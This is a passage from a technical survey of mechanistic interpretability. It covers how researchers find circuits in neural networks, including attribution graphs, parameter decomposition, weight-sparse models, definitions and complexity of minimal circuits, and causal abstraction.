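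x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε,

where the v's are the directions, the f's measure how strongly each is present, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. On any one input, nearly all the f's are zero. Each f is a node and so is each ε, which Marks and colleagues call an error node. Including the errors keeps the decomposition exact. In the small Pythia model they studied, the errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

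They tested the approach on subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". Their faithfulness measure is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to explain most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. This comparison favours features, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more than a single neuron. When the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell severely.

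They also examined one circuit by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". To keep the work manageable, they raised the threshold for including nodes until 86 were left. Some of these features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start of the clause that follows the subject, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the end of that clause. This account is easy to understand, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

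Small circuits may not require learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *ADAG*, where they build their graphs from neurons. Part of the disagreement with Marks and colleagues may come from the word "neuron". Marks and colleagues use it for any coordinate of an activation vector, including those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues use only neurons inside MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function applies to each one separately and gives it a distinct role.

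### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder's features describe a vector, but the network's own MLP blocks still compute the next one. The influence of one feature on another therefore passes through a complicated nonlinear function. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by replacing the MLP blocks themselves. They train a transcoder, which receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to produce the same output from a small number of active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

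a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1ℓ a₁ + D_2ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓℓ a_ℓ.

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ. E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero.

Replacing every MLP block with the features produces what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. A replacement model with 10 million features gave the same top answer as the original 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, so the test was harder than one on ordinary text.

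Agreement on half the prompts is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things: the weights that each attention head gives to each position, the scales used in normalisation, and the difference between each MLP block's real output and the rebuilt one. They hold all three fixed. The differences become error nodes, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write for a transcoder TC at a single layer as

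e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x).

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds, so before the threshold, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution from a source s to a target t is the edge weight,

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source. The number w(s→t) measures how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation, added up over every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

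The same calculation works for the last step of the exclusive-or network, where v_out = v₁ − 2v₂. On the input (1, 1), v₁ is 2 and v₂ is 1, so the two edges into the output have weights of 2 and −2, which add to the output of 0. On (0, 1), the edge from v₁ has a weight of 1, and v₂ does not appear because it is inactive and attribution graphs include only active features.

In a full graph, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group of paths runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. Another group runs from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball, which have positive edges to "basketball"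 and negative edges to "football".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that the shares add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths from it. If A is the matrix of shares, this sum is

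B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the exclusive-or example on (1, 1), v₁ and v₂ each have an influence of ½, although their contributions cancel.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, roughly a tenth of all nodes. The table shows how one graph for an acronym shrinks as this percentage falls. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for. Error nodes and pruned nodes both lower it.

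| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### What the fixed steps hide

Holding the attention weights fixed makes the edges exact sums, but the graph then doesn't explain where each head attends. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text that later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier, but it omits the central step of the induction circuit, finding the token that came after the previous "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B without showing how the model picked out the right option.

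Error nodes can hide just as much of a circuit. When researchers gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see which features led to a refusal but could not trace what had activated those features.

The corrected model satisfies Sun and Toneva's conditions when the task consists of that one prompt. A constant that stores the right output also satisfies them, so the exact match is not evidence that the features work like the network's own MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph. The graph's measure of one feature's influence on a later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature, where 1 would mean the same ordering. When they made the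 same changes in the original and corrected models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

Some of the mismatch comes from the cross-layer design. On a prompt that asks for Denmark by analogy with another capital and its country, single-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced those seven with features in the first layer that write to all later layers. The shorter path is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the graph leaves that process out.

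### Edges for one prompt and edges for a task

An edge in a causal model means that one variable can affect another. The exclusive-or output depends on v₂ for every input, because changing v₂ always changes the output. An attribution edge is a number for one input, and the edge from v₂ is zero for three of the four inputs. The graph for (0, 1), like a circuit on the smaller task S′, therefore can't be used to distinguish exclusive or from ordinary OR. ACDC keeps or removes each edge depending on its average effect over a dataset, and the edges it keeps have no numbers attached.

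An edge's attribution does not measure the effect of removing the edge's source. Removing a feature from the original model could change the attention weights, and other components could compensate, as the backup name movers do in the indirect-object task. The graph holds the attention weights fixed and omits inactive features that could take over.

One way to go from single prompts to a whole task is to average over inputs. Over the four inputs of the exclusive-or network, the edge from v₁ has an average weight of 1 and the edge from v₂ has an average weight of −0.5. On S′, the average for v₂ is 0. Marks and colleagues also average effects over examples. When the examples don't share a template, they first sum each feature's effects over all positions, which discards information about position.

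Another option is to use weights that don't depend on the prompt. For two transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues calculate V, the fixed part of w(s→t), which comes from what s writes to the residual stream and t reads directly from it. But because millions of features share the stream, V may be large even between two features that are never active together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

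They filter out such connections by multiplying V by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

V · E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t],

where E means the average over many texts. The filtered list was much easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the product a_t a_s is always zero, and the formula gives no weight to a connection that matters a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues say the goal of circuit research is a graph whose nodes and edges remain valid on all inputs, and that their own graphs are valid only locally.

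### Pieces of the weights

All the nodes so far hold activations. In parameter decomposition, the nodes are pieces of the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, v, and outputs a multiple of another direction, u. In the exclusive-or network, the first layer's weights are all 1, so a single piece with u = v = (1, 1) reproduces the whole weight matrix. It adds the two inputs and sends the sum to both neurons. This decomposition has one node where the neuron graph has two, because both neurons use the same weights and differ only in the constant that the second subtracts.

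The pieces can cross architectural boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces that were in use, and found that those in attention layers typically span several heads. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position.

To determine which pieces a given input needs, Bushnaq and colleagues train another network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. They then multiply each piece by a number between g and 1 and require the output to stay nearly the same. A piece with g = 1 is therefore unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The earlier *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) chose these multipliers at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the multipliers that change the output most. Like the patching-robustness guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic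 Interpretability*, their method requires the output to match over a whole range of replacements, but the search may miss the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the match always holds.

The difference can be very large. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers searched for the pieces responsible in two ways. The first search tested only removing the other pieces and found six responsible pieces. The second also tested setting the other pieces to random and harmful strengths, and found 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for each graph, depending on what happens to the pieces outside it.

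| Graph | Others removed | Random strengths | Harmful strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb and promote a pronoun. These six are enough to produce the answer when all the others are removed. But the full model also contains pieces that promote other words, and the six-piece graph leaves out whatever counteracts them. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on finding subgraphs by masking.

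The researchers' own decomposition is also inexact. With only the important pieces active, the model's prediction error rose to the level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A longer search for harmful strengths broke the decomposition completely. The researchers argue that robustness to every possible choice of strengths would not be desirable, so it remains unsettled how strict the test should be. The edges are also limited because they are gradient estimates for one prompt, much like the edges in attribution graphs.

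### Networks trained to have few edges

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, change the network instead of the method of analysis. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. A node is a single neuron; a single coordinate of a query, key or value; or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The graph and its edge weights therefore come directly from the network and are the same for every input.

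The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that performed well when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key to find the opening mark, and the second's as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, most of which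 are not used for this task.

A second circuit shows how knowing every node's function, and not only which heads are involved, helps predict a model's failures. To close a nested list, the model needs two brackets instead of one. One head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat nested lists as flat. The full model failed in this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

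Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. With a fixed number of parameters, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an interpretable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

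Limiting activity instead of weights takes less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time. An ordinary model reached the same prediction error with an eighth as many neurons. A language model then wrote descriptions of the neurons in both models and used them to predict when each neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model and 61 percent for the ordinary one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

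For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Setting every neuron outside an 11-neuron circuit to zero reduced this probability to 95 percent of its original value, which the researchers report as a faithfulness of 0.95. Setting only the circuit's neurons to zero reduced it to 20 percent of the original. On 15 other prompts, the circuits had a median of 12 neurons, and 14 of the 15 reached the same faithfulness with at most 50 neurons.

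These are small circuits for natural text, but the test covers only one token on one prompt with one kind of replacement. Bushnaq and colleagues' six-piece graph also did well on a similar test. The starting point is also small, with at most 40 active neurons at each position. The nodes do not include attention heads, so the circuits do not show how information moves between words.

Because the sparse model's units are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also check how well other methods recover them. They gave an autoencoder and a transcoder the right number of features. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest learned direction was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder. If this carries over to ordinary models, graphs built from learned features only approximately describe the network's own parts.

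### Few complicated nodes or many simple ones

The number of nodes is a poor measure of how much a circuit leaves unexplained. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and the indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, but a handful of weights completely specify the first, while the second involves tens of millions. Coarse nodes are adequate for identifying which components to study or switch off. Predicting what a network will do on a new kind of input also requires knowing the function each node computes, which is much easier to work out for small nodes.

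Using small nodes shifts the difficulty from interpreting each node to interpreting the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Most of the work is merging features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, if the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a researcher might merge all the features related to Texas. Researchers who start with small nodes therefore end up with larger ones, but they define these by meaning rather than by the model's architecture.

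Patel and colleagues automated the grouping with a language model. For 97 of 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from Dallas to Texas, their method found a group for that step. The right answer became less likely when they suppressed the group and more likely when they doubled its strength. But on arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known structure. The right grouping can also change from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them.

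## How small a circuit can be, and how hard the smallest is to find

Once researchers have chosen their nodes, they usually look for a circuit with as few of them as possible, partly because a small circuit is easier to check. A circuit with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so a computer can test every combination of 13 edges (8,192 subsets) but not of 400. And if a circuit has no superfluous parts, removing any part will break it.

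The size of the smallest circuit depends on how faithful it has to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same text, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The adversarial copy was also trained to predict the text after small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings. Both models chose the right name in more than 99 percent of indirect-object sentences. Elimadi ranked each model's edges by their estimated effect, kept the top ones and patched the rest. The table gives the smallest tested number of edges that recovered each share of the logit difference lost when every edge is patched.

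| Training | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70 percent, but at 95 percent its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. These circuits may not be the smallest possible, because a different, smaller set of edges might perform as well.

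### Four meanings of "minimal"

Suppose we have settled on a test that labels every circuit either faithful or unfaithful. It could be a threshold, such as 90 percent, or one of the certified guarantees covered earlier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four versions of minimality that work with any such test. The weakest comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A faithful circuit is

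- **quasi-minimal** if it has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful;
- **locally minimal** if removing any single component makes it unfaithful;
- **subset-minimal** if removing any non-empty set of components makes it unfaithful;
- **cardinally minimal** if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

As long as the empty circuit is unfaithful, each version implies the ones above it. A small graph from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that the reverse is not true. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes, which we call g₁ to g₆. With ⊕ for exclusive or, the nodes compute

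g₁ = x₂

g₂ = g₃ = x₁

g₄ = g₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

g₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

and the output is g₁ ⊕ g₂ ⊕ g₃ ⊕ g₄ ⊕ g₅ ⊕ g₆. Two equal terms cancel, so g₂ cancels g₃, g₄ cancels g₅, and the graph computes x₂. Removing a node sets it to 0. A circuit counts as faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs, and 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes do. The table shows how many of these meet each version of minimality.

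| Version | Circuits that meet it | Example that fails the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | 8 | g₁, g₂, g₃ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | g₂, g₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | none (the circuit is g₁ alone) |

The full graph is quasi-minimal because removing g₁ changes the output to 0. It is not locally minimal, because removing g₆ changes nothing. The circuit with g₁, g₂ and g₃ is locally minimal, because removing any one node gives a wrong output. It is not subset-minimal, because removing g₂ and g₃ together leaves g₁, which is correct. The circuit with g₂ and g₄ computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. It is subset-minimal because neither node computes x₂ alone, but it is not the smallest circuit, because g₁ alone also computes x₂.

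Quasi-minimality, the weakest version of minimality, excludes none of the faithful circuits here. The circuit with g₁ to g₅ is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes makes it unfaithful, although *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents it as only quasi-minimal.

### Removing one part at a time

Many search methods, including ACDC, use greedy removal. They start with the whole graph, test each component once in a fixed order, and permanently remove it if the circuit stays faithful without it.

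The algorithm goes through the six-node graph from g₆ to g₁ and first removes g₆. Removing g₅ while g₄ remains would change the output to x₁, so it keeps g₅. It keeps g₄ for the same reason. Removing g₃ or g₂ would give x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing g₁ would give 0, so it keeps all three. The algorithm returns five nodes although one is enough, and every other order leads to the same result.

One pass does not guarantee even local minimality, because a component that was necessary when the algorithm tested it may become superfluous after later removals. Repeating the process until a pass removes nothing guarantees local minimality. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so a single pass takes 32,491 tests, while repeated passes can take up to about 528 million.

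Adolfi and colleagues' binary search needs only about 15 faithfulness tests. It lists the components and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it removes more components, and otherwise it puts some back. Each step halves the range left to search. The search stops when the circuit is faithful but would fail without the next component on the list. This makes the circuit quasi-minimal, because removing that one component is certain to break it.

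An algorithm with a weaker guarantee can still return a smaller circuit. In the six-node graph, with the list running from g₆ to g₁, binary search first removes g₆, g₅ and g₄, and the remaining three nodes are faithful. If it also removes g₃, the circuit is no longer faithful, so it returns g₁, g₂ and g₃. This circuit is smaller than the greedy one because binary search removed g₄ and g₅ together.

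Such cancelling pairs can make a locally minimal circuit arbitrarily larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example in which one node outputs x and any number of pairs each add and subtract ReLU(x). Removing half of a pair breaks the circuit, so greedy removal keeps every pair, even though the first node alone gives the right output.

Niels and Iván describe a network with the same structure in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, where node A does the whole task and the +1 and −1 nodes cancel. Whether it passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test depends on how finely researchers divide it into nodes. It passes if +1 and −1 are separate nodes. If they are merged into one, the computation is the same, but the network fails because removing the merged node changes nothing. The circuit containing only A and −1 also passes, because removing −1 changes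 the score a great deal, even though the change is an improvement.

Subset minimality avoids these problems. It rules out the three-node circuit because A alone is faithful. If removing a node has the same effect as removing all its pieces, splitting nodes also can't make a non-minimal circuit minimal, because any group of nodes that could be removed before the split can still be removed as pieces. But checking subset minimality may require testing every subset.

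### When greedy removal is enough

Greedy removal does reach a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test in the six-node graph is not monotone, because the circuit with g₁ alone is faithful but adding g₂ changes its output to x₁ ⊕ x₂.

To see why monotonicity helps, suppose greedy removal returns a circuit C, and some smaller circuit D inside C is also faithful. Some component is then in C but not in D. When the algorithm tested this component, the current circuit contained all of C, and removing the component made it unfaithful. But the circuit left after the removal still contained all of D, so by monotonicity it was faithful, which is a contradiction. Therefore no such D exists, and one pass is enough.

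Ordinary tests are often not monotone. In the indirect-object task, for example, some heads lower the score of the correct name, so adding one of them can make a passing circuit fall below the threshold. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a stricter test that can be monotone. The circuit must match the network on every input in a region, even when the components outside the circuit are set to any values that inputs from that region, or a larger one, can produce.

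Under this test, a component added to the circuit takes its real value instead of a replacement. That real value was already one of the allowed replacements, so the larger circuit should be tested only in cases where the smaller one has already passed. This reasoning requires that whenever we combine some components' values from one run with other components' values from another, a single input could produce the same combination. The exclusive-or network fails this condition on its binary inputs because patching can give its two hidden neurons a pair of values that no single input produces.

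### A lower bound from blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, as the circuit with g₂ and g₄ shows. With a monotone test, researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest by studying blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes the whole network unfaithful.

Every faithful circuit contains at least one component from every blocking set. If it contained none from some blocking set, it would lie within what remains of the network after removing that set. By monotonicity, what remains would be faithful, so the removed set would not be a blocking set. Conversely, a circuit that contains at least one component from every blocking set must be faithful. If it were not, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them.

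A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets. The search can proceed in stages. In a network with components a, b, c and d, for example, a circuit might be faithful if it contains a and at least one of b and c.

1. Remove each component on its own. Only removing a breaks the network, so {a} is a blocking set. Every faithful circuit therefore has at least one component. The smallest hitting set is {a} itself, which is not faithful.
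2. Remove each pair that doesn't include a. Only removing b and c breaks the network, so {b, c} is also a blocking set. The smallest hitting sets are now {a, b} and {a, c}. Every faithful circuit therefore has at least two components.
3. Test {a, b}. It is faithful, so no circuit is smaller.

Stopping early still gives a lower bound on circuit size, because a circuit that hits all the blocking sets must hit the ones found so far. If greedy removal has produced a circuit whose size equals this bound, no smaller circuit exists.

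*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tried this on the 31-neuron digit classifier, using 50 images and blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than the bound, and in some runs the greedy circuit matched it. Binary search was the fastest method but gave the largest circuits, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. The approach suits small graphs, since the classifier has only 4,991 sets of up to three neurons, while GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion sets of up to three edges.

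### How hard the search is in general

Adolfi and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could do much better. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a node, and classified problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the network. A problem is tractable if that time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. It is NP-hard if a tractable algorithm for it would also give tractable algorithms for a large family of well-known problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any of these problems, and most computer scientists think none exists.

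Their local problems concern the network's output on one given input, and their global problems concern all possible inputs.

| What to find or decide | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A faithful circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A subset-minimal circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| A quasi-minimal circuit of any size | tractable | open |
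| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that share a member with every faithful circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, here by running the circuit on the given input and comparing outputs. If the circuit must work for all inputs, checking even one proposed circuit may take a search through every input. This global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a classification that reflects the extra difficulty. Researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into logical formulas and give them to existing solvers, which often work well, but no efficient translation of this kind is known for the global problem.

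Finding a small faithful circuit is still hard, in a related technical sense, even when the network is shallow, its weights are small and the circuit itself is small. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient approximation methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and ones that can come within any chosen percentage of its size. They also rule out three kinds of method that use chance or tolerate occasional failures. Their results do not by themselves exclude an efficient method that always finds a circuit within some larger fixed multiple of the smallest, such as ten times its size.

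Some useful problems are tractable, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, or finding a quasi-minimal set of neurons to patch so that the network gives a chosen output. Deciding whether a network's output stays the same when any few neurons are removed from a given group is hard in general, but manageable when the group is small.

These are worst-case results, so they mean that no fast method works for every network, but training might still produce structure that makes small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that ACDC runs in a reasonable time, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, although it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains why its circuits are often unfaithful or contain superfluous parts. But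 the choice of ablation and measure can produce the same faults, so the faults are only weak evidence that small circuits are hard to find in trained networks.

The proofs also set removed neurons to zero and require the circuit's output to equal the network's exactly. Researchers usually accept an approximate match, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether accepting one makes the search easier. The results apply most directly to circuits of neurons, including those inside a transformer's MLP blocks.

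### Training a model to have a small circuit

Another way around the difficulty is to change the model until its circuit is small. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), Senthil Kumar describes a method that alternates between removing edges and training. The original weights stay fixed, and only an adapter, a small set of added weights, changes. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated effect on the task.
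2. Patch the weakest 30 percent with values from an altered prompt.
3. Train the adapter so that the reduced model's output probabilities match the original model's.
4. Accept the cut if task accuracy has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and prediction error on other text, measured by perplexity, has risen by no more than 5 percent. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B, and four tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, repeated sequences and Python documentation. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuits were smaller than those the strongest existing search method found in the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

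The condensed circuits ranged from 3 to 1,976 edges. Nineteen had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven of these contained no smaller faithful circuit. Seven of the others had one to three edges too many, and the last had 12 edges when 3 were enough. Senthil Kumar calls the eleven "exactly minimal", which here means subset-minimal. The tests covered only subsets of each circuit, so a smaller faithful circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model. In the unchanged models, the circuits of matching accuracy had a median of 416 edges, far too many to test every subset.

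A circuit with few edges is not necessarily simple. When Senthil Kumar removed edges in pairs, every circuit tested had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects. The edge count also excludes the computation inside each head and MLP block, which the adapter can change. Training may therefore have moved some of the computation from the removed edges into the remaining components.

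It is harder to show that a condensed circuit explains the original model. Condensed circuits give the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5 percent of test prompts. They also predict the original's mistakes better than circuits of equal size taken from the original itself in 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible. But the adapter was trained to imitate the original's outputs, so these results are not strong evidence that the condensed circuits compute them in the same way.

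The edges give some evidence about the mechanism. The larger circuit from the unchanged model typically contained all the edges of the condensed one, but only 8 percent of the edges in a random set of the same size. Some overlap is expected, because both searches rank edges by the same method. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 17 of the condensed circuit's 24 heads are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps all three main name movers but drops some of their backups. Senthil Kumar describes it as a sufficient part of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it.

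A more direct test changed the signal that, in Wang and colleagues' account, steers attention away from the repeated name. If the account is right, this change should make the model switch to the other name. The condensed circuit switched in 93 percent of cases, but the unmodified model did so in only 64.5 percent. The condensed circuit therefore fits the account better, which suggests that the unmodified model also uses routes that condensation removed.

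After the training that condensed the indirect-object task, Senthil Kumar restored every edge in the adapted model and ran an ordinary circuit search for all four tasks. The indirect-object circuit was about 16 times smaller than in the original model, while the circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size. The small circuit is therefore at least partly a product of the training, and a claim that the original model works the same way needs to be tested separately on the original weights.

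## From a circuit to an algorithm a person can read

A circuit can be small and faithful but still unreadable. To explain it, researchers propose an algorithm that a person can follow, then have to show that the circuit carries out the algorithm's steps, not only that it gives the same outputs. As the standard for such explanations, Geiger and colleagues propose causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

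### Adding three numbers in two steps

Suppose a network takes three non-negative numbers and outputs their sum. It has three hidden neurons:

n₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

n₂ = x₂

n₃ = x₃

y = (n₁ + n₂)/2 + n₃.

One researcher proposes that the network first computes p = x₁ + x₂ and then y = p + x₃. Another proposes that it first computes q = x₂ + x₃ and then y = x₁ + q. Both algorithms give the right sum on every input, so choosing between them requires examining the network's inner workings.

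The average of n₁ and n₂ always equals x₁ + x₂, so these two neurons together can stand for p. To test this, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 9). Then we run the base input again with n₁ and n₂ held at their values from the source run.

| | Base | Source | Base with p swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| n₁, n₂, n₃ | 4, 2, 3 | 13, 5, 9 | 13, 5, 3 |
| p | 3 | 9 | 9 |
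| Network's output | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Algorithm's output | 6 | 18 | 12 |

The algorithm correctly predicts what the network does after the swap. The rival algorithm predicts the wrong output when we swap n₂ and n₃, which seem a good place to look for q because their sum always equals q. The source run has q = 14, so the rival algorithm predicts an output of 1 + 14 = 15. After the swap, n₁, n₂ and n₃ are 4, 5 and 9, and the network outputs 13.5. The outputs differ because n₁ also depends on x₂ and still reflects the old value of x₂.

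### Alignments and the two conditions

Geiger and colleagues define an alignment between a detailed model L and a simple model H as a partition of L's variables into cells, together with a set of maps. Each variable of H has one cell, and an optional extra cell holds the variables of L that have no counterpart in H. For each variable of H, a map π turns the values in its cell into a value of that variable. In the example, the cell for p contains n₁ and n₂, π averages their values, and the extra cell contains n₃.

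π can map different values of a cell to the same value in the simple model. For example, the pairs (4, 2) and (6, 0) both give p = 3. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls the set of all cell values that map to the same value a fibre. It requires π to be defined for every value the cell could hold, while Geiger and colleagues let π be undefined for some values.

The intervention in the example is a hard one, meaning that it fixes variables at constants. Let τ be the map that applies π to every cell, and let ω turn each intervention on L into the matching intervention on H. Then H is an abstraction of L if

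τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a match, where Solve lists the values of all the variables. Setting n₁ alone does not determine p, so the comparison leaves that intervention out. Sun and Toneva divide the requirement into two conditions:

- **Reading:** on an ordinary run, the alignment recovers all the algorithm's values from the circuit's values.
- **Intervening:** intervening on the circuit and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting the circuit and then intervening on the algorithm.

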